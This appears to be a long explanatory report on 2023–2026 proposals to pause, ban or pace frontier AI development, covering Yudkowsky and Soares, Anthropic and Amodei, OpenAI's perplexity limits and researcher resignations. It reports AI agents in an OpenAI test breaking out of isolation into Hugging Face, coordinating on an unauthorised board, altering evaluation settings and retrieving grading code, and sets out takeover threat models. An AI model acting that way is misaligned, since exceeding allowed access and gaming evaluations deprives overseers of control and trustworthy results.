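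In his comment on the October 2025 statement, he set out conditions for lifting the ban. He expected frontier systems to surpass most individuals at most cognitive tasks within a few years. Before anyone went on to superintelligence, scientists would have to work out how to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use", and the public would need a much stronger say. He described these as steps to "safely advance toward superintelligence", so he objects to the current approach but leaves open the possibility of another. He has been looking for one himself through LawZero, a non-profit he launched in June 2025 to build AI that can explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.

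Bengio gave his best-known estimate in July 2023, when he told ABC News in Australia that he put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at around 20%. He based the figure on other guesses, including a 50% chance that AI would reach human-level ability within a decade and a greater than 50% chance that AI, or people using it, would then act against humanity on a large scale. Because the estimate covers deliberate misuse as well as loss of control, it is not directly comparable with Hinton's. Bengio does not rest his case on the exact number, either. In October 2025 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that even a 1% chance of a catastrophe such as extinction would be unacceptable.

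### Yudkowsky and Soares's worldwide halt

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Soares is its president. Yudkowsky did not sign the pause letter, because he thought it understated the danger and its demands were too weak. On 29 March 2023, a week after the letter's date, TIME published his alternative proposal under the headline "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down".

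He wanted governments to shut down every large cluster of the chips used to train AI and to ban large training runs worldwide, indefinitely, with no exception for armies or governments. Governments would cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lower the cap over the years as better methods let developers do more with less, and track every advanced AI chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster, he wanted other countries to be prepared to destroy it by airstrike, and he thought preventing large training runs was worth some risk of nuclear war. The only exception he might have allowed was for systems trained only on problems in biology, and not on text from the internet.

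The two men published a fuller version in September 2025 in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want governments to gather the most powerful chips into facilities under international monitoring. They suggest limiting unmonitored owners to eight of the best chips of 2024, thousands of times fewer than a frontier training run uses. They set the limit this low because nobody knows where the danger begins. They would also make it illegal to publish research into more efficient training methods. States would enforce these rules by treaty and, as a last resort, by force, even against countries that had never joined. The international regime that Barnett describes comes from the same institute and covers many of the practical details.

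Their argument has five main premises:

1. Companies are trying to build superintelligence, and one of them may succeed.
2. Developers train AI systems without being able to choose precisely what goals the systems end up with.
3. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would have uses for the matter and energy that people need to live, and no strong reason to spare them.
4. It would be capable enough to win any conflict with humanity.
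5. Nobody could learn from the first failure, because nobody would survive it.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares conclude that building superintelligence with anything like present methods would kill everyone. They argue that a halt has to cover the whole world because one project anywhere would be enough to cause this.

The first premise has good support. *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, a page on the book's website, points to plans by Microsoft, Amazon and Google to spend $75 billion to $100 billion on AI data centres in 2025. It also quotes Hassabis, who was asked whether he was trying to cause an intelligence explosion and replied, "No, not an uncontrolled one". The second premise also has experimental support, including the coin-collecting agent that learned the wrong goal.

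The third premise is much harder to test. The behavior of an agent in a simple game is little evidence of whether a wrong goal in a superintelligence would be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares rely heavily on a comparison with evolution, which selected people for having children but produced people who invented contraception. The comparison makes a mismatch between training and goals plausible, but it does not justify the near certainty of a lethal mismatch that they claim in their book's title. Several prominent researchers reject their conclusion outright.

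The case for their proposal depends heavily on how certain they are. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% can sensibly support audits, approval rules or a slower pace, but would find it much harder to justify bombing a data centre or risking nuclear war. Even without fighting, an agreement on this scale would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's technological lead, exposing secrets to inspectors and creating some openings for authoritarian governments. Advocates accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence would be worse.

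### Theorists are not builders

People who say that "the people building AI" want to shut it down sometimes have Yudkowsky in mind. He and Soares have spent years on the theory of how a very capable AI might behave and how to align it, but neither has trained a frontier model.

The argument from the builders' alarm depends on the speaker having inside knowledge and a financial reason to keep quiet, and neither man has either. Yudkowsky was writing about the danger of superintelligence in the early 2000s, long before frontier models existed, so his view cannot have come from observing their behavior in a laboratory. He could still be right, but his job title adds no support to his case, which has to be judged on its premises.

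The two groups are not entirely separate. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had got many people interested in AGI and had helped DeepMind get funding. Some developers may also have become worried about AI because of him. Where that happened, a theorist's and a developer's warnings of extinction are not independent evidence, even though only one of them works at an AI company.

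### Can a law define superintelligence?

The main objection to a ban is that nobody can define superintelligence well enough to outlaw it. The Future of Life Institute itself has given more than one definition. The note above its statement describes superintelligence as able to "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Its press release omits "significantly" and has "most" instead of "essentially all". A system that beat everyone at three-quarters of cognitive tasks and failed at the rest would be illegal under the press release's definition but legal under the note's.

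Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had recently advised the White House on AI, made a broader version of this complaint in an exchange that Mowshowitz collected. He thought the statement was easy to sign only because it was vague, and that any workable version "would not feel nice to sign". He argued that a ban would fail as soon as somebody could build superintelligence unless it was enforced worldwide, which would require a global body with almost unchecked power. He also could not see how existing research could continue under a rule that forbade a technology until it was proven safe. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, agreed and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter.

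Max Tegmark, the institute's president, replied that people had rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". The blogger Scott Alexander likewise defended stating the aim first and working out the details later. Another supporter answered the worry about unchecked power by pointing out that governments already ban unsafe technologies without creating all-powerful bodies to do it. Ball answered that limits on child labour are far easier to put into practice, and that he and Tegmark disagreed about the nature of intelligence.

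Tegmark's reply is enough to defend the statement as a statement of purpose, because people can reasonably oppose something before lawyers have settled its limits. But Ball has found a real difficulty for anyone writing the law. Unlike a child's age, which an inspector can check before the child starts work, a model's abilities can't be reliably measured before it is trained, so tests could show that a model is superintelligent only after it had been built.

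Legislators would therefore have to ban something they can measure in advance, such as the number of chips or the amount of computation in a training run. Child labour laws similarly use age as a crude substitute for maturity because it is easy to check. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a limit of eight chips, which doesn't require a definition of superintelligence. That limit would also bring many university laboratories under international inspection, including some whose models nobody considers dangerous.

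## What the AI companies and their staff asked for in 2026

Few people at the frontier companies signed the October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, but many made their own requests in 2026. Between June and November, Anthropic, employees of several competing companies, Amodei and OpenAI published five texts about the speed of AI development. Some of the authors want the means to slow down later and others want to start slowing down soon, but none asks for frontier training to stop now.

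### Anthropic wants the option to slow down

In *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published on 4 June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", so that alignment research and social institutions could keep up. Scientific American correctly understood this as a call for frontier companies to be ready to slow down.

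Favaro and Clark want it to be possible to slow AI development, and they think an effective slowdown would "likely be a good thing". But everyone could end up less safe if careful companies slowed down and careless ones caught up, so they want ways of checking compliance to be in place first. Anthropic's research institute would help to develop these.

Favaro and Clark argue that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. This is harder than most arms control because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, the equipment has many ordinary uses, and a company that secretly carried on could take the lead. They cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles, as evidence that verification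 can work. They add that such arrangements took decades to build and that AI leaves much less time.

They do not propose a threshold for starting a pause, in computing power or anything else, and they do not propose a length.

They want the option because AI has begun to speed up AI research. Some of the best evidence comes from a test that Anthropic repeats with every model it releases. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The speed-up depends on how inefficient the original code was, so the comparison between models is more informative than the number 52.

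Anthropic also asked a group of Claude agents to work on the open research problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers scored each attempt by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

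Claude was weaker at deciding what to do next. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model of November 2025. In the same test on 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

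Anthropic took these measurements of its own product, and it used Claude to judge some of the results. The company is fairly open about the problems. Its engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but it says this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, which the company suspects is also too high. Human review of the new code has become a bottleneck.

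The evidence supports the claim that AI is speeding up research, but not that research can already run without people, and Favaro and Clark distinguish between the two. Of the futures they describe, they think the most likely is one where AI does most of the work while people still choose the direction and judge the results. They want the option to slow down partly in case they are wrong and AI learns to do those jobs too.

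### Employees ask for tools to slow down later

In July, staff at competing companies signed a similar request. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support international work on technical and governance tools that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research, meaning research that AI systems do themselves.

They write that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", but they do not ask anyone to slow down yet. They also write that no company or country will slow down on its own while its competitors keep going. The US government could grant the request in full by funding research and opening talks, without any training run having to stop.

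The statement had 1,386 signatures by 19 September. The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI (Jakub Pachocki), Anthropic (Jared Kaplan), Meta AI (Shengjia Zhao) and the start-up Thinking Machines (John Schulman), as well as Legg of Google DeepMind and Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. Unlike most people who signed the 2023 pause letter, several of them direct the research that the tools would slow.

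The shared text warns that AI capabilities may accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control" the resulting systems. About a hundred signatories added personal comments, and their concerns vary. Gao, of OpenAI, fears for human survival. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wants to avoid "catastrophic harms". Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, objects to a race with no assurance that AI will serve the public interest. Christian Ryan of Anthropic, who is not American, thinks US support matters for the liberties of the free world.

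Signatories also had different ideas about what should happen next. Schulman signed to help people recognise that they might need to coordinate, and he hoped that the labs would start designing the tools before the government got involved. Sutskever thought that slowing down would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

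An accident at OpenAI that same month illustrated the worry. The company was testing how well its AI agents could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It intended the agents to work in isolation, but they broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing company.

METR, the evaluation group, investigated the agents' behaviour and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test, rather than to steal the answers. In an account that Mowshowitz quoted in his newsletter in November, OpenAI also said that on 19 July five agents ran commands on its own research computers, changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code.

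Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. The incident resembles the coin-collecting experiment in that respect, but this time hundreds of agents were cooperating and could do damage outside the test.

Amodei gave the incident a lot of weight in his September essay, though he accepted that it had hurt nobody and done very little economic damage. He worried about a group of agents that was just as misaligned but much more capable. He thought that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He expected the possible damage to keep growing if capabilities advanced without better safeguards.

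This forecast assumes that alignment will not improve much while capabilities do. That is a reasonable worry, but Amodei hopes to change that by slowing down. His 6-to-12-month window runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can check the prediction yet. The incident does show that a leading developer failed to contain its own agents. Amodei thinks blaming OpenAI alone would be a mistake, because similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

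### Amodei asks for a slower pace

As recently as June, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei, 2026) described a more cautious kind of advocacy. It said that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures that kept options open or gave the public better information, such as transparency laws and chip export controls. Amodei thought these measures were not enough, though they had seemed to be all that was possible.

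By September, Amodei was writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities" of models. His reasons were the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building its own successors. He believed this growing role had made progress drastically faster since about the summer.

He proposed that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and that outside evaluators confirm they had done so. He said that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He set out three steps.

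*Embedded evaluators* come first. Every frontier company would give a team from an outside body such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Without embedded evaluators, outsiders would have trouble telling whether a company that had promised to slow down was doing so.

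Anthropic committed to this step at once, without waiting for its competitors. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists some of what the evaluators would monitor: how much of Anthropic's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents' actions, and how it divides its computing power between uses. Anthropic expects these figures to change if companies agree to slow down, so the figures could eventually show whether a slowdown was real.

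*Democratic coordination* means that frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Amodei notes that some useful forms of cooperation are legally difficult and would need government support.

*Global coordination* would extend the effort to authoritarian states as far as possible. Amodei writes only that the United States and other democracies should attempt this, and he stresses that compliance would be hard to verify. He does not insist on taking the steps strictly in order.

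Amodei did not support a pause when the Future of Life Institute asked for one. He thinks the idea "made little sense back then" because nobody had a good use for the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. He compares slowing down to align them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that current models can teach researchers a great deal about how training goes right or wrong. If slowing down gave researchers even a year or two more before AI reached critical capabilities, he believes their alignment work in that time could greatly reduce the risk.

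This is a fair argument against a pause for alignment research, but the institute also called for outside audits, new regulators and legal liability for harm. Governments could have worked on all of those during a six-month pause, while models were still weak. Amodei himself says that slowing down now would give the public time to deliberate about AI, and a pause in 2023 could have done the same.

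### How his competitors replied

Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed a slower pace in September. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, had already named Hassabis in her comment on the July statement as one of the AI leaders who publicly supported the ability to slow down.

Altman also proposed to the UN Security Council in September that countries adopt shared standards for frontier AI, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Pachocki published a more technical proposal in November.

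Agreeing to slow down commits a company to much less than agreeing to stop, and a company can support shared standards while training a larger model.

### Five principles for a law

At the end of November, Amodei turned his September proposal into an outline for US legislation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping or pausing AI development more firmly than before, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes that people can build it safely. He says that if Anthropic ever stopped believing this, "we would stop".

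Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported the details of the five principles.

The first, *risk assessment*, would require a company to assess the risks each time it began training a frontier model or using one internally. The company would also have to disclose serious incidents and share sensitive information with evaluators or regulators.

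*Testing and auditing* would be compulsory. Government agencies or licensed organisations would check models for risks involving biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other threats to national security. If a model presented an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, its use inside the company or even its training. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process for these decisions, so that officials cannot make them arbitrarily or in secret.

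The principle of *embedded evaluators* would make Anthropic's voluntary step a legal duty for every frontier company.

A *speed limit* would prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei suggests a waiting period during which a company could not use a new model with "significantly greater capabilities" to help improve later ones. He compares this to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to slow the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

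Finally, under the principle of *pacing the frontier*, legislation would moderate how quickly capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei wants a law because a single company that defects could put the public at risk. In his words, "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that a federal law should mostly set a minimum standard that states can exceed, and that companies that comply should still be open to lawsuits for harm they carelessly cause. To keep China from overtaking American companies that slow down, Amodei would block its access to advanced chips and foreign data centres, and have companies guard their models and methods more closely.

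Amodei opposes a general halt, but his proposal would let the government block training. Officials might stop one company from training a dangerous model while the rest of the industry carried on. How often they did this would depend on what counts as an unacceptable risk.

### Would the waiting period buy enough time?

Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates the effect of such a wait using a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delays artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait, which Anthropic has said it will try voluntarily, delays it by 37 days.

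The effect is small because researchers could keep working during the wait with the best model already in use, which would be only slightly weaker than the new one. The exact number of days depends on the forecasting model's assumptions, but this weakness in the proposal does not. Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's current proposals would not provide the year or two he hoped for in September. His principle of pacing the whole industry might provide more time, depending on how slow a pace the law required.

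Some critics think Amodei has chosen the wrong goal. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) recalls comparing AI developers to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. After the September essay, he had complained that Amodei wanted to slow down to 50 when the driver needed to stop. When he read about the 14-day wait, he decided that 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

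*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, explains the disagreement more fully. Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

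Lifland and Amodei mainly disagree about how long it will take to make advanced AI safe. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two would help a great deal and that good decisions can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks that getting the risks that low would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China. He therefore thinks that a slowdown by American companies alone would not provide enough time, and that an agreement with China is probably essential. Both timetables are uncertain because nobody knows how much research it will take to align a superintelligence.

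Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that careful development will be enough without really arguing for it. Mowshowitz agrees that carelessness would make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with present systems. But he notes that Anthropic's strategy of staying near the front and setting an example for its competitors makes sense only if the example is good enough. He thinks Anthropic's best practices are still "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence.

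### OpenAI proposes limits that can move

OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November, the same day as Amodei's second essay. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, begin by saying it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but they also want to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human ability.

Altman and Brockman propose that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". A company would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before going past each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people became more capable. They also write that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future, and they think every frontier lab should make the same commitment.

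*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Altman and Brockman's warning that even if developers managed to align AI perfectly, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". If they are right, solving alignment would not be enough to justify building the most capable system possible, because people would also have to understand what it was doing. Altman and Brockman therefore want the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor the models.

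As Constantin pointed out, they do not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies respected it or what would happen to a company that didn't. In a short commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is a little harsh, since a limit that moves when a company demonstrates better safeguards could still hold back a company without any. But no company can break the rule until somebody sets a number for the limit and chooses who will judge whether companies have exceeded it.

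### Perplexity as the measure

OpenAI does suggest a unit for the number. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and, at each point, assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on up to p<sub>N</sub> are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then its average loss is

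L = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) / N

and its perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random between four equally likely options. If the probability rose to one half, the perplexity would fall to 2. Lower scores are better, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity below which companies agreed not to go.

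*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki had argued for this measure a week earlier. He wanted a score that would allow comparisons between developers and could inform shared safety standards. He also published OpenAI's scores, although they gave competitors a clearer view of the company's position. He proposed that labs adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and that each lab promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a set milestone in understanding and monitoring its models.

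A threshold in computing power weakens as training becomes more efficient. Perplexity has a clear advantage here because it reflects better training methods, however little computing they use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who made this argument but doubted that perplexity was exactly the right measure for pacing.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures in return and welcomed the chance to work on shared measures. He regards loss as an excellent research tool but has several objections to using it as a limit.

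Perplexity measures only the first stage of training, not the reinforcement learning that follows, so two models could have the same perplexity but very different abilities by the time customers use them.

Kaplan also thinks that the measure is easy to game, and that limiting it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which it doesn't count. A company that had reached the limit could keep improving its models this way. That could be worse than having no such limit, since rewarding a model for results is how the coin-collecting agent learned the wrong goal.

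Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tries to estimate how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. It tracks the scores of open-weight models, which anyone can download, on an index that combines many capability tests. Among models with the same perplexity, scores rose 52% as fast as they did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). If the same were true of the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress.

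Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to them, because his models came from a period with no cap, when developers could still improve both stages of training. Under a cap, developers would presumably work harder on reinforcement learning, so progress might slow by less than half.

Altman and Brockman want to limit AI relative to people, but a perplexity score does not show how a model compares with a person at designing a drug or running a company. Somebody would have to work out which score corresponds to which level of ability, and keep revising the answer as later training improved.

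### The requests compared

The following table applies the five questions from the start of this report to each text.

| Text | Activity to slow or stop | Threshold | Duration | Who would have to act | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June | Frontier development, but only if the world later decides to slow it | None | Temporary, with no length given | Labs at or near the frontier, in several countries | Left open for later agreement |
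| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Nothing yet; the request is for tools to pace automated AI research later | None | None | The US government, supporting an international effort | Nothing to end |
| Amodei, September | Rapid growth in capabilities, while training continues | The three steps set none | No fixed period; he hopes to gain a year or two | Anthropic first, then companies in democracies, then other countries | No end date in the three steps; evaluators confirm that companies have taken enough time |
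| Amodei, November | Use of the newest models to improve later ones; also any model the government blocks | "Significantly greater capabilities" for the wait; "unacceptable risk" for a block | 60 to 90 days for each new model, under a standing law | All frontier companies, under US law | The wait expires; officials decide about blocked models |
| OpenAI, November | Progress beyond each capability limit | Perplexity suggested, with no figure | Until a company shows sufficient safeguards | All frontier labs, by agreement | Proof of safeguards, with no judge named |

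OpenAI's proposal is the hardest to classify because it resembles pacing but includes a conditional pause. Altman and Brockman want development to continue, but a company that reached a limit without adequate safeguards would have to stop there until it had them, even if that took ten years.

The immediate effects of each proposal would be modest. Under the June and July proposals, researchers and diplomats would start designing ways to verify a slowdown. If companies took the first step in Amodei's September plan, outside evaluators would work in their offices while training continued. His waiting period would be more noticeable, because a company that had just finished a much stronger model would have to do its AI research with the previous one for two or three months. OpenAI's limits would not stop anything until the labs had agreed on the first one.

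## Researchers who resign or warn from inside

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic in protest and explained why in seven posts on X. Amodei published his September essay four days later. By 13 September Coxon's first post had 169 million views, according to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. Many of the best-known researchers who had left AI companies with public warnings worked on safety, but Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first stage of training. He had therefore helped to build the capabilities he was warning about.

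### What Coxon accused the companies of

Revkin (2026), in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*, reprinted all seven posts. Coxon wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. In his view, people at Anthropic had grasped it, but believed nobody else would act responsibly and so they had to reach superintelligence first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a private company should not be launching.

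He also wrote that the people developing AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity before the decade is over, and that senior people who sound calm in the press admit their fear in private. He was well placed to report what his colleagues believed, and they could confirm or deny his account, but it is much weaker evidence of what AI will do.

Coxon told TIME, in an interview reprinted in The Bhutanese's *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, that he had concluded AI was speeding up and was not under control, and that no single breakthrough had made him leave. He did not reveal any hidden danger. The speed was clearest to him in mathematics, where OpenAI had just used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. He feared that similar progress in AI research would lead to still faster progress.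 The Hugging Face break-in had persuaded him that the problem of controlling AI was still unsolved.

He also told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, adds that the researcher never called either company's safety work fake. When he calls the companies irresponsible, he is mostly objecting to building this technology in a race at all, however careful they are.

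### What he wanted to stop

Coxon's posts contain only one proposal for a halt, and he hedged it. He thought recent accidents had made pacing agreements between American companies more feasible, but he doubted the world was on track to prevent a global race. He wrote that preventing one "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". He gave no threshold or length for the ban and did not say who would impose it. He appealed directly only to researchers at the labs, urging them to consider whether to keep their heads down or "call for different conditions".

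Forlini (2026) complained in Fortune that the researcher had failed to answer the most essential question, what anyone should do about it. That was a fair criticism of his posts, but he was more specific in interviews. He told TIME that the leading companies should, at a minimum, agree not to accelerate recursive self-improvement by relying on their powerful internal models. He also told the *Wall Street Journal*, as Common Dreams reported, that no company could responsibly develop AI that outperforms people at a range of tasks unless governments intervened or companies slowed down together. His minimum request is a form of pacing, and the ban he floated would be a pause.

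### Hubinger's reply

Companies usually don't respond to resignations like Coxon's, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied within a day that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". His own estimate of the chance was more than 10% within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that it was not clearly on track to solve the problem. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) gives the reply in full.

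Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but not necessarily about the date. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, about 2030, while Hubinger's estimate runs to 2036. Hubinger's estimate covers only human extinction, so the risk that people survive but lose control would be additional. The plan Anthropic lacks is for superintelligence, not for the models it sells today. Stanciuc slightly overstated this when he wrote that Anthropic "is not on a path to finding one", since Hubinger had said only that it was not clearly on track. Hubinger did not ask anyone to stop anything, and he kept his job.

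Several colleagues backed the two men. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years. He was speaking for himself, not for the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). Marks also said that many developers' staff "desperately want to slow down", according to The Washington Times (2026). Members of OpenAI's safety team also supported slowing down (The News International, 2026, *Why AI's own builders are suddenly begging you to slow down*).

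Marks added that more senior employees tend to worry more. If he is right, the fear is not confined to junior staff who know little. But he gave no figures, and the pattern could also arise because Anthropic's most senior people were already worried before they saw any frontier model like today's. MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021 and have presented it as the more responsible developer ever since.

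Amodei told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more" than he disagreed with him. As paddo observed, they agreed about the danger but not about what to do, because Coxon was willing to consider a ban and Amodei had just ruled out halting training.

### What "more than 10%" means

Hubinger's figure is a well-informed person's judgement of how likely the outcome is, not a measurement. An insurer can estimate the chance that a house will burn down by counting fires in many similar houses, but nobody has built a superintelligence, so there are no past cases to count.

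Forecasters can show good judgement by making many predictions. If they are well calibrated, about one in ten of the events they rate at 10% will happen. A single estimate is much harder to check. If everyone is still alive in 2036, that will hardly count against Hubinger's judgement, because Hubinger may well have thought survival was the more likely outcome.

People often reach such figures by multiplying other guesses, as Bengio did for his 20%. Suppose someone sees a 50% chance that a company builds superintelligence within ten years, a 50% chance that it then has the wrong goals, and a 50% chance that it then kills everyone. The result is 12.5%. A colleague could look at the same data, put each chance at 30%, and get less than 3%. Hubinger gave no such steps in his reply, so an outsider who disagrees can't tell which of his assumptions to dispute.

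The figure also depends on how people describe the outcome. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, said in 2023 that there was perhaps a 10% to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which most people died. He also spoke of up to a 50% chance of "doom" shortly after AI reached human level, Fortune (2023) reported. A journalist could quote either number as his estimate of AI risk.

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains that inside a lab, a "10%" chance of disaster can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside hear it much as they would hear Boeing's head of safety say that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of disaster. As in Hinton's bus example, a very uncertain estimate can still justify caution.

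Some computer scientists think the true figure is far lower. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport argues that Hubinger's fear concerns one narrow kind of system, agents that run for days without supervision, with hacking tools and few safety checks. He thinks companies could stop developing these with almost no effect on their projected revenue. He does not believe that agents built on language models can become superintelligent on their own, because their abilities are too uneven.

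Newport's remedy is more specific than anything in Coxon's posts, and it might have prevented the summer's break-ins. But Hubinger was writing about superintelligence, which Newport doesn't expect this kind of agent ever to reach. That is also a personal judgement, and results like the one on Navier–Stokes make it harder to defend.

### Earlier departures

Hinton left Google in May 2023, after ten years there. He had worked on neural networks, not on a safety team. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, says that Hinton left specifically so he could speak freely about risk. He had no complaint about Google, which he said had acted responsibly. He was 75 and near the end of his career, so giving up a senior post was a smaller sacrifice than it would have been when he was young. He did not leave to demand a halt, and most of the policies he has supported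 since stop short of one.

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He had jointly led the team responsible for aligning superintelligence, and he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to TIME, his team had struggled to get computing power even though OpenAI had dedicated 20% of its total to the problem. He wanted the company to change its priorities rather than stop developing AI. He joined Anthropic the same month and continued similar work there.

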